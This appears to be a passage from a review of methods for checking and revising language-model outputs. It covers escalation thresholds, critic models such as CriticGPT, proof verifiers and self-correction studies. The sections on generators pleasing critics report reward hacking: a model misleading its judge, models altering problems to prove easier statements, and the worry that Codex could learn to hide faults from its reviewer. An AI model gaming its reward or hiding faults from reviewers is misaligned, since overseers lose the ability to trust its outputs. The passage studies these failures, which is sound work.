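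Every model escalated less often as the hint became more accurate, but the accuracy at which a model escalated half the time varied widely. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, the fitted value was above 100%, which means that they would escalate most predictions even with a perfect hint. Neither model size nor family predicted this threshold. No threshold is right or wrong without a stated trade-off between errors and escalations, but an operator who replaces one model with another could greatly change the number of escalations without intending to.

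The researchers then told two models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, so the correct rule is to accept an answer only if it has at least a 75% chance of being right. The table shows how often the models made the choice the rule requires.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning, no costs stated | 61.9% | 73.2% |
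| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely affected Qwen unless it could also reason at length. It helped GPT-5-mini even with minimal reasoning, and more reasoning helped further. The best combination still made the wrong choice about one time in eight, although the prompt supplied the accuracy and left only simple arithmetic. The conditions with more reasoning used only 50 scenarios each, compared with 250 for the others, so their results are less certain.

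Fine-tuning almost eliminated these mistakes. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of how to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The model then chose correctly nearly 100% of the time, including on a kind of task left out of the training. Without the hint, it did the arithmetic correctly but invented an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, so at the four-to-one cost ratio, where the decision is sensitive to the exact figure, it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. Training can thus teach a model the escalation rule, but applying it still requires a reliable estimate of *p* from another source.

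## Critic models that write out what is wrong

An uncertainty score can flag a doubtful output for review, but it doesn't show the reviewer where to look. Pinocchio, for example, was close to chance at judging single steps of a solution. A critic model can point the reviewer to specific faults by listing them in writing, but the list can leave out real faults and include invented ones. Many ways of reducing one of these errors increase the other.

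### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that OpenAI trained to criticise ChatGPT's answers, mostly short pieces of Python code. Its critique is a list of comments, each attached to a passage quoted from the answer. The training had four steps:

1. A contractor edits ChatGPT's code to insert a subtle bug, and describes the bug as if they had found it in a code review. In one example, a function that should return several separate empty lists returns the same list several times, so a change to one appears in all of them.
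2. The same contractor ranks three model-written critiques of the code alongside their own description. They also rate whether each critique mentions the inserted bug, misses a serious problem, invents a problem or contains a "nitpick", a complaint too small to matter.
3. OpenAI trains a reward model to predict these rankings.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

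To keep the bugs difficult, OpenAI gave contractors a critic model and asked them to confirm that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts.

Inserting bugs makes the ratings more reliable. Contractors who read a critique of ordinary code may not know whether an obscure claim is true or what the critique missed, and they often disagree about which of two critiques is better. They agree much more when they can check whether a critique caught a known bug. McAleese and colleagues also trained critics only on unmodified code, and these did much worse, although GPT-4 rather than people graded that comparison.

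The disadvantage is that the critic learns to look for the bugs that contractors think of inserting. CriticGPT learned not to report several kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. On bugs that people had found in ordinary ChatGPT answers, it could be less thorough than ChatGPT unless OpenAI added a search procedure.

Training the critic seems to matter more than just adding a second model. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) reports that small trained critics raised the solve rates of six coding agents by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points, and that untrained critics helped less.

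### Trading missed faults against invented ones

Longer critiques catch more bugs and also contain more invented ones. CriticGPT's search procedure, Force Sampling Beam Search, lets an operator choose a point on this trade-off without retraining the critic. The software makes the critic begin a new quotation from the code, so that it has to comment on something even if it would otherwise have stopped. It samples four versions, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and makes the critic start another quotation in each. Four rounds produce 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 candidate critiques. The software then picks the one with the highest value of

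$$\text{reward score} + \lambda \times \text{number of quoted passages}$$

Each critique's total is its reward model score plus λ times its number of comments. In an example with invented numbers, a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five comments scores 0.4. The shorter critique ranks higher when λ = 0.1 (1.2 against 0.9), but the longer one ranks higher when λ = 0.3 (1.9 against 1.6). Because false comments add as much to the total as true ones, only the reward model's score guards against invented faults.

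OpenAI's usual setting produced about four comments per critique. McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting would be best for producing training data, because testing each one would require a separate round of data collection and training.

### What CriticGPT and its human partners found

On code with inserted bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. On bugs that an earlier rater had found in ordinary answers, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 62.8% of the time. They preferred them to ChatGPT's critiques 62.7% of the time, which OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) rounds to 63%.

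The human critics were contractors with a median of five years of Python experience, and they typically spent about 50 minutes on a critique. They wrote fewer comments than the models and sometimes didn't know the software library involved. So the comparison is between CriticGPT and ordinary paid raters, and it doesn't show that CriticGPT beats an expert.

In one test case, a critique contained both a useful finding and a weak objection. ChatGPT wrote a function meant to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir", and its code checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT flagged that files in another folder whose name starts the same way would pass the check, which is a real security hole. It also flagged that the function opened files only for reading, which is hardly a fault.

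OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a human rater had called "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique in hand. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In the other 76%, the reviewer considered the problem not serious or not real. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers to a similar degree. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the critic's contribution, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and a critique can persuade a reviewer of a fault that isn't there. Still, the critic found hundreds of errors that the first raters had missed.

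In the human-critic teams, contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments and less often added new ones, so their main contribution was to remove false claims. The teams wrote more comprehensive critiques than unassisted contractors and invented fewer problems than CriticGPT alone. But raters preferred the teams' critiques to those of unassisted contractors 60.4% of the time, no better than the 62.8% for CriticGPT alone.

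A critic can also catch errors that an uncertainty score misses. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to estimate whether someone had tampered with code. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. A loop that sends only low-confidence outputs to its critic would therefore lose some of the critic's most useful findings.

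The critics didn't help much with very hard code. In one experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a competition programming problem was correct, without running either. Critiques didn't significantly improve their accuracy. McAleese and colleagues suspect the cause was a mismatch in computation, since they had sampled ChatGPT many times to get a correct solution but used only one critique for each solution.

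### The code reviewer that OpenAI deployed

CriticGPT was given only a short piece of code, while many bugs in real software depend on how a change interacts with other files. The code reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues described in December 2025 can read the whole repository and run code. With these abilities, GPT-5 caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms than it did with only the changed lines. Training GPT-5 for code review improved its results further. The extra context improved both precision and recall, while CriticGPT's search could only raise one by lowering the other.

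Instructions still move the reviewer along the trade-off, from reporting only certain and critical faults to reporting everything it can find, and OpenAI favours precision. Rearranging its formula for the value of a comment gives the lowest probability of being right at which the comment is worth posting:

$$P(\text{correct}) > \frac{C_{\text{verification}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{saved}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}$$

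The table applies this to four comments, with invented costs in minutes and a false-alarm cost of 20 minutes throughout.

| Comment | Saves if right | Time to check | Lowest probability worth posting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typo in a note | 5 | 1 | 84% |
| Ordinary bug, easy to check | 60 | 10 | 37.5% |
| Ordinary bug, hard to check | 60 | 60 | 100% |
| Bug that would cause an outage, hard to check | 1,200 | 60 | 6.6% |

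Using a single confidence threshold for all comments would therefore be a mistake. A reviewer should mention a possible outage even if the warning is probably wrong, but mention a typo only if it is nearly certain. Checking a comment can take a long time. In a talk about the reviewer, Trębacz recalls dismissing comments as wrong and finding out only after an hour's investigation that they were right. A reviewer that can run code could shorten the check by attaching a failing test, which would make less certain comments worth posting.

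Overall, 52.7% of the reviewer's comments lead to a revision. The share is 53% for human-written changes and 46% for changes that OpenAI's coding agent Codex writes entirely by itself. The reviewer comments on 36% of those Codex changes. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code. The gap could mean that more of its comments on Codex's code are wrong, but people may also be less willing to fix code they didn't write.

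OpenAI also tested how much computation the reviewer needs, using faults that an earlier reviewer had reported and people had confirmed. The reviewer found a large share of the serious faults with a small fraction of the tokens the generator had used, and more computation mostly reduced false alarms. But recall was consistently lower on Codex-written code and fell faster as the reviewer was given less computation. The test supports the idea that checking can take less computation than writing, at least for the kinds of faults an earlier reviewer could find.

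*CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) is an outside measurement of AI code review tools, based on more than 500,000 code changes they had reviewed on GitHub. A language model compared each tool's comments with what the developer did next. Precision was the share of comments that matched a later fix, and recall was the share of the developer's later fixes that the tool had suggested. In spring 2026, Codex had a precision of 66.1%, the fifth highest of 15 tools. Its recall wasn't among the five highest, so it was at most 46%. One tool had the highest precision, 75.5%, and another had the highest recall, 49.9%.

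Codex's precision is higher here than in OpenAI's own figures partly because Zhang and colleagues excluded changes with no human activity after the review, which were more than half of the total. Experts who judged 150 comments without seeing the developers' reactions thought 60.7% identified real issues, so roughly four in ten comments from deployed reviewers may be mistaken. The recall figures are probably too high because they include bugs that developers fixed in response to a comment but leave out bugs that nobody noticed.

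The size of a code change affects the results more than its programming language or subject. The combined score for precision and recall (F1) was nearly 28 points lower for changes of 1,000 lines or more than for changes of up to 50 lines, almost entirely because recall was much lower. Two members of the team work for Greptile and Augment, which sell tools in the ranking, and Greptile came second in precision. These ties give less reason to doubt the effect of size, which was similar for every tool. That effect is also more worrying than the ranking because coding agents are making the average change longer.

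### Critics that check other critics

Training can encourage a critic to invent faults. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found this problem when they trained a verifier for mathematical proofs in ordinary language. Such proofs have no test suite, and a correct final answer doesn't show that the reasoning is valid, so someone has to read every step. Experts gave each proof a score *s* of 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it had a fatal flaw. The verifier wrote an analysis of the faults and predicted the score as *s′*, for which it received

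$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

This reward does not depend on the analysis. Suppose a proof deserves a score of 0.5 because of a gap in step 7. A verifier that predicts 0.5 but reports a nonexistent error in step 3 still gets the full reward of 1.

Shao and colleagues address this by adding a second critic, called a meta-verifier, to check the first one's analyses. Experts rated a set of analyses by whether the reported faults existed and justified the score, and the meta-verifier learned to predict their ratings. The verifier's reward becomes $R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$, where $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's rating. In the example, a rating of 0 for the imaginary error reduces the reward from 1 to 0. The average quality of the analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores stayed equally accurate. Because the verifier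 was trained to earn high ratings from that same model, some of the improvement may come from learning what the meta-verifier rates highly rather than from inventing fewer faults.

Checking a reported fault is easier than finding one, and Shao and colleagues used this to label new proofs without experts. The verifier analyses each proof many times, and the meta-verifier votes on whether to confirm each analysis that reports a fault. If enough of the analyses giving the lowest score are confirmed, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault is confirmed, the proof gets a score of 1. Unclear cases are sent to experts or dropped from the dataset. This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training.

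*OpenCodeReview* (2026) describes a code reviewer with a similar second check, which deletes a comment only if the changed code directly contradicts it. On a test with 1,505 known comments, the full system had a precision of 25% to 38% and a recall of 12% to 20%, depending on the underlying model. The general-purpose agent Claude Code had a higher recall of 23% to 29% with two of the models, but a precision of only 7% to 8%. Real faults missing from the known comments count as false alarms, so all these precision figures are probably too low.

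*CIVER* (2026) tests a reported fault by editing the code. If the fault is real, repairing it should change the fault's score a lot, while an unrelated edit should barely change the score. After training on this principle, the system distinguished faulty code from its repaired version in 77% of matched pairs. Random guessing would get 50%, so the method is useful but far from a reliable filter.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

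Later work on proof verifiers also found that a correct verdict is weak evidence of a correct critique. *ProofVerifier* (2026) reports that when training rewarded only the verdict, the written reasoning sometimes became abnormal, and severe deterioration often followed within 5 to 10 training steps. Training stayed stable for more than 300 steps when a second model filtered out abnormal text, but that model didn't check the mathematics.

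*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether verifier models correctly explain what is wrong with a proof. Experts marked the errors in 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, and a model compared each verifier's reasons with the experts' notes. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but its reasons matched the experts' notes for only 55.1% of the invalid proofs. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore came with a wrong or incomplete explanation, which could lead a reviser to change the wrong step.

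Models also differ in how strict they are. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of invalid ones. GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for instance treating a conventional omission as an error. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) tested 20 frontier models on competition proofs and also found that they fall short of expert-level agreement.

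*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides tests for the same weakness in medicine, science, law, programming and other subjects. A critic has to decide whether a solution is flawed and, as a separate task, name the error that an expert found. In one set of programming examples, every argument reaches the right verdict about a program but misdescribes its fault. The critic has to explain what is wrong with the argument, which is the job of a meta-verifier.

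Kong and colleagues also trained their own verifier, starting from a 35-billion-parameter model and adding one ingredient at a time. The table shows the results on 94 proofs held out from training.

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Reward for the right verdict | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Reward for the right verdict and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% |
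| Also more expert-marked proofs, mostly invalid | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| Also repaired, valid proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| Also eight checks, all of which must accept | 79.4% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.5, highest setting, for comparison | 63.2% | 80.0% |

Rewarding the verifier's reasons helped it reject invalid proofs, although with so few proofs the five-point difference could be chance. The balance of the training data had a larger effect. When most training examples were invalid, the verifier rejected too many proofs, and adding valid ones corrected this.

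The last step shows that repeated checks by one model differ little. If mistakes in the eight checks were independent, a valid proof would pass all of them only about 19% of the time (0.814 to the eighth power). But 79.4% of valid proofs passed all eight, so the verifier nearly always repeats its judgment of a valid proof. Repeating the check still caught more invalid proofs, but it took eight times the computation.

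Expert marking is the expensive part of all these methods. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with Lean, a formal checker for mathematical proofs. A model writes each step of a proof in both ordinary language and Lean's language, without feedback from Lean. Lean then finds the first formal step that fails. A second model classifies the failure as a mathematical error or only faulty syntax, and the verifier is trained on the ordinary-language steps alone. This produced 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps.

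With this data, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters labelled every step correctly in 74.7% of test proofs, up from 48.2%. The same training on PRM800K, a set of human-labelled solutions, reached 60.3%. Four commercial models scored between 71.7% and 80.3%. But the test proofs came from the same process as the training data. On outside proofs from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the trained Qwen model scored 66.4% and the commercial models scored 80.7% to 85.4%.

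Some of the labels mark correct steps as errors. Claude Opus 5 examined 30 flagged steps from each of the two largest classes of mathematical error and judged 13 of the 30 in each class to be sound. In most of these cases, Lean had rejected the formal version of a step that was correct in ordinary language. A verifier trained on such labels learns to flag some correct steps, and part of its lead on the test labelled in the same way may come from reproducing these labelling errors.

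### When the generator learns to please the critic

Developers also use critics to train generators, by rewarding outputs that the critic approves of. Shao and colleagues' proof generator writes a proof and then an assessment of it. Leaving aside a check of the format, its reward is

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{score}}\,R_{\text{meta}}$$

where $R_{\text{proof}}$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $R_{\text{score}}$ measures how close the generator's own score comes to it, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ rates the written assessment. A generator that produces a fatally flawed proof and admits it accurately gets 0.24, but if it claims the proof is perfect it gets nothing. A correct proof with an accurate assessment gets 1.

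Human experts judged that the trained generator's proofs fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of the 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. The experts had no part in the reward for these proofs, so their grades are good evidence that the generator learned mathematics as well as how to satisfy its verifier.

Using a critic's judgment as the training reward is risky because the critic can accept wrong outputs. If those are easier to produce than right ones, the model will learn to produce them, which researchers call over-optimization or reward hacking. *QED* (2026) reports a simple case in which models writing proofs sometimes changed the problem slightly, for instance by strengthening an assumption, and then proved the easier statement. A critic that checks only the steps of the proof would miss the change.

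*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) measured how the effect grows. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical and scientific questions. A verifier model rewarded each answer based on which criteria from a list it marked as met. Three stronger models from different companies judged the same criteria without influencing the training. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share of the verifier's newly marked criteria that all three outside judges rejected.

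With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, that share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly marked only about 10% of all medical criteria as met. The two measures have different denominators, but the contrast suggests that a verifier's accuracy on ordinary outputs is a poor predictor of its performance once a generator trains against it. With the stronger gpt-oss-120b, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

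A stronger verifier didn't solve the whole problem, because the lists of criteria were incomplete. After medical training with gpt-oss-120b, the outside judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the criteria, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they didn't. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less factually correct. About 90% of the weight in the criteria went to things an answer should contain, and very little to errors it should avoid. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each combination only once, so the exact figures could vary.

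*Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures over-optimization in a similar way, by grading each answer with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. Its "overclaim fraction" is the share of criteria that the training judge marks as satisfied but the stronger judge rejects.

This approach assumes that the generator can't fool the stronger judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a case where it did. They treated gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to imitate it. Some judges gave a score directly, and others reasoned first. Both kinds agreed with gpt-oss-120b about equally well on a fixed test (0.88 for the largest direct judge and 0.89 for a reasoning judge, where 1 is perfect agreement).

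The direct and reasoning judges had very different effects as rewards. Generators trained against the direct judges eventually got nearly perfect scores from them, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger direct judges only delayed this. Generators trained against the reasoning judges scored highly with gpt-oss-120b as well. But one of them, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, had learned to mislead the judge instead of doing the task, which Liu and colleagues discovered only by reading 100 of its outputs. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which judges a public test of creative writing. The small model scored 89.6% there, above Gemini 2.5's 85.2%. Growing agreement between a training judge and a stronger one can therefore mean that the generator has learned to fool both.

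OpenAI keeps the critic that rewards Codex during training separate from the reviewer that developers see. Trębacz and colleagues give two main reasons. First, the two jobs need different settings. A training check should catch as many errors as possible, can tolerate false alarms, and can use extra information about the task. The deployed reviewer has to infer what the developer intended, and its false alarms waste people's time. Second, training a generator too hard against one critic may produce habits that critic rewards, such as overcautious or stylised code, which would make the code worse to review.

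The separation is only partial, because the reviewer and the generator are the same underlying model. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that Codex could learn to write code that gets past its own reviewer, and that they have no clean way to measure this. They track how often comments on Codex's code lead to changes, and take the rate of 46% as a sign that the reviewer still works. But that rate reflects precision. If Codex learned to hide some of its faults, the reviewer would make fewer comments, and the rest could be just as useful. The recall test wouldn't reveal the hidden faults either. Planting known bugs in Codex-written changes, as CriticGPT's contractors did with ChatGPT's code, would measure recall more directly, although planted bugs may be easier to spot than faults a model has learned to hide.

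## Revising an answer after criticism

A critique improves an output only if the reviser can act on it. To revise an answer, a model has to detect that something is wrong, locate the error and correct it, and it can fail at any of these steps. A critic or formal checker can take over detection and location, but a model reviewing its own work without help has to do all three.

### Reconsidering without new information

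The simplest way to revise an answer is to ask the model to review it and try again. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that this often made answers worse. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered questions, criticised their own answers and answered again, for up to two rounds. In a separate run, the researchers stopped the loop as soon as the model's answer matched the correct one.

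| | First answer | After two rounds, no outside information | Loop stopped by correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

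Stopping the loop this way keeps the model from changing right answers, but it can also make guessing look like self-correction. The common-sense questions have five options, so a model that replaced each rejected answer with a random untried option would score about 88% after two rounds, close to GPT-3.5's 89.7%.

Some arithmetic shows why unaided revision so easily does harm. Suppose a share *a* of first answers is right, and revision spoils a share *s* of the right answers and fixes a share *f* of the wrong ones. The new accuracy is $a(1-s) + (1-a)f$, which is an improvement only if

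$$\frac{f}{s} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

For revision to raise accuracy, a model that is right 60% of the time has to fix wrong answers at more than 1.5 times the rate at which it spoils right ones. A more accurate model has to leave right answers alone more reliably, and at 95% accuracy the ratio has to be above 19.

Two comparisons by Huang and colleagues suggest that earlier work overstated the benefits of revision. In one, three copies of a model debated a set of mathematics problems and reached 83.0% accuracy using nine responses per problem, while a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%. In the other, they took a writing task from the Self-Refine paper and moved instructions from the feedback prompt into the first prompt. The first draft's score rose from 53.0 to 81.8, and self-correction then lowered it to 75.1.

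Reasoning models can have the same problem. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) separately counted the wrong answers that revision fixed and the right answers it spoiled. On Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, one round of Self-Refine fixed 5.1% of DeepSeek-R1's answers and spoiled 37.8%, lowering its accuracy from 84.7% to 52.0%. OpenAI's o3-mini fixed and spoiled 11.2% each, so its accuracy didn't change. Across five tasks, Self-Refine lowered average accuracy from 69% to 61% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 73% to 70% for o3-mini. When the models instead restated the problem as a general template of variables and constraints and then solved it again, the averages rose to 72% for DeepSeek-R1 and 78% for o3-mini. Two of the five tasks have only 30 problems each, so these modest gains are uncertain.

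### Gains and losses by task

A later benchmark gave more favourable results. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) applied a range of self-correction methods to several models, with about 100 questions per dataset. The table shows the average change in percentage points for four of the methods. Reflexion has the model write a reflection on its mistakes before trying again, and RARR looks up outside sources.

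| | First answer | Self-Refine | Reflexion, no tools | Reflexion, with tools | RARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 80.8% | +4.7 | −11.2 | +7.2 | +4.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 80.0% | +1.1 | −16.1 | +2.3 | +0.6 |
| GPQA, science | 18.6% | +22.1 | +0.7 | +8.3 | +18.3 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 86.5% | +5.3 | −18.8 | +3.4 | +2.5 |
| AQUA, algebra | 61.2% | +8.2 | −12.9 | +7.0 | +5.6 |
| MATH, competition problems | 75.1% | +6.7 | −10.1 | +6.2 | +7.7 |
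| HumanEval, programming | 72.7% | – | – | – | +4.6 |

The two Reflexion columns are the most informative because the method is the same and only the access to tools differs. Reflexion lowered accuracy on five of six tasks without tools and raised it on all six with them. This fits the conclusion of an earlier survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), that self-correction works where reliable outside feedback is available.

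Self-Refine's gains are harder to reconcile with the earlier results, since it uses no outside information either. The table compares several calls to a model with a single call, a kind of comparison that Huang and colleagues objected to. The largest gain, 22 points on GPQA, starts from a first-answer accuracy of 18.6%. GPQA questions normally have four options, so random guessing would score 25%. The lower score suggests that many answers failed for some reason other than choosing the wrong option, such as their format, and part of the gain may come from fixing that.

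The benchmark's published averages are also slightly too favourable, because on five tasks they leave out the worst method, Reflexion without tools. Including it changes the average effect on CommonsenseQA from a gain of 0.2 points to a loss of 1.8. Tie and colleagues also found that models with built-in reasoning gained little from extra self-correction and took much longer with it.

### Finding an error and fixing it

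Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, attribute failed self-correction to difficulty locating the mistake. The models they tested struggled to find logical mistakes but did better on all five reasoning tasks when told where the mistake was. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), models had trouble finding the error in a student's wrong solution even when given the reference solution.

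Later results suggest that knowing where an error is often isn't enough to fix it. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini its own failed solutions to correct. The model fixed 16.9% when told only that the answer was wrong, and 19.9% when a detector also marked the suspect words. Marking the true errors instead helped only slightly more.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) measured the steps separately for three older models on 500 school mathematics problems. The last column shows the results when the model received its own guess about where the error was.

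| | Wrong answers | Recognised as wrong | Corrected without a hint | Corrected with its own hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% |

Claude 3 Haiku corrected nearly three times as many errors as it recognised, probably because it solved the problem again when asked to check its work. The detection figures are hard to interpret on their own, since Li tested only wrong answers and a model that called every answer wrong would score 100%. DeepSeek-Chat fixed eight errors with hints and five without, which contradicts Li's conclusion that hints hurt all three models. For the other two, a wrong hint may be worse than none, because it directs the model to a step that was correct.

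Li also argues that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, such as misreading the problem, and that these are hard to correct. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because it depends on 30 wrong answers from the strongest model, and the models classified their own errors.

The structure of an answer can make its errors easier to find. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had models write one complete step at a time, so that a model could identify a faulty step and resume from there. This improved self-correction by 15% to 31% when the model was given an outside signal that its answer was wrong, so a working system would need a source for that signal.

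### The self-correction blind spot

A model may also have the knowledge to fix an error but not use it. To test this, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error in two places. In one condition it appeared in the user's message, and in the other at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. The blind spot is the relative drop in the model's success rate:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in own text})}{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in user's text})}$$

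For instance, a model that corrects 80% of the errors in the user's text and 28% of the same errors in its own text has a blind spot of 65%. The average over 14 open-weight models without built-in reasoning was 64.5%. Some models did not even correct the claim that 1 + 1 = 3 when it was in their own reply.

Tsui traces this to training data. Typical examples for teaching a model to follow instructions contain polished answers, most without words such as "wait" or "however" that signal a correction. The typical answer has 30 such words in one large set of reasoning examples and 170 in another. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, and fine-tuning a small Llama model on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced it by 76.0%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

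Tsui measured the 64.5% on planted errors and didn't ask the models to check their text, as a checking loop would. The figure therefore doesn't mean that models overlook two thirds of their own mistakes. When Tsui showed models their own real errors as if someone else had made them, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. That is a lower bound on the share of errors a model could have caught but didn't. Most of the rest may be beyond the model's ability.

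*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) found a similar effect from changing the label that shows who made a wrong claim. Its experiments supplied the wrong claim in advance, but a real system would first have to detect it. They also included no correct claims, so they don't show how often relabelling would lead a model to change a correct claim.

### Reviewing in a fresh session

If models overlook errors in their own text, an obvious remedy is to hide who wrote it. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. The model reviewed each piece under four conditions: once in the session that had produced it, twice in that session, in a new session that contained only the finished piece, and in a new session that also contained the original request.

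| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, finished piece only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session, with the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The fresh session clearly beat a second review in the same session (*p* = 0.004), but its small lead over a single ordinary review could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.26). In an earlier version of the paper, Song also claimed an advantage over the single review, but withdrew the claim after finding that 92% of the comments in one of the single-review runs appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so they might not be what the model had written. Without that run, the difference was no longer significant.

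The remaining result is also hard to interpret, because the same-session reviews were in Korean, like the material, while the fresh-session reviews were in English. An operator who wants a second review should probably still start a new session, since this takes little effort. But the reviews in every condition missed more than 70% of the planted errors, so hiding the author removes at most one obstacle to finding them.

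### Correct criticism that doesn't lead to a correction

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models that did not have to detect or locate their own errors. After a model attempted a problem, GPT-4.1 mini, which was given the right answer and often the full solution, explained what was wrong without revealing the final answer. The first model then tried again, up to ten times. The loop stopped at the first right answer, so accuracy could not fall from one round to the next.

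Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off below the score a model would reach if it used all the feedback correctly. After ten rounds, even the best models were 15 to 25 percentage points short of that score on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 3 to 8 points short on GPQA. Detailed feedback did help. With it, Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the AIME problems, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

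For four of the tasks, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues examined the problems that Claude 3.7 never solved, with and without extended reasoning. Bad feedback explained some of these failures, but in 62.8% to 100% of them the feedback was sound and the model didn't use it successfully. They call this resistance, although the category also includes cases where the model tried to follow the advice and couldn't. Multiple-choice questions give better evidence that models stick to wrong answers despite feedback, because models often returned to the same one or two wrong choices when they could have solved any question by crossing off each rejected option.

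More random sampling alone barely helped. Drawing 25 answers and discarding those the model had already tried worked better, but accuracy still fell short of the target. The models' initial confidence, the familiarity of the topic and the number of reasoning steps didn't explain which problems stayed unsolved. Different models got stuck on different questions, so passing an unsolved problem to another model may be more useful than another round with the same one. The study's strongest solver dates from early 2025, and newer models may use feedback better.

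### Exact fault reports and eight revisions

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, removed the remaining doubt about the quality of the feedback by having a program write it. They gave 19 models 1,440 writing tasks with rules that a formal checker can test, in three equal groups:

- **Length.** The text must have an exact number of words, from 10 to 500, and include certain words or phrases.
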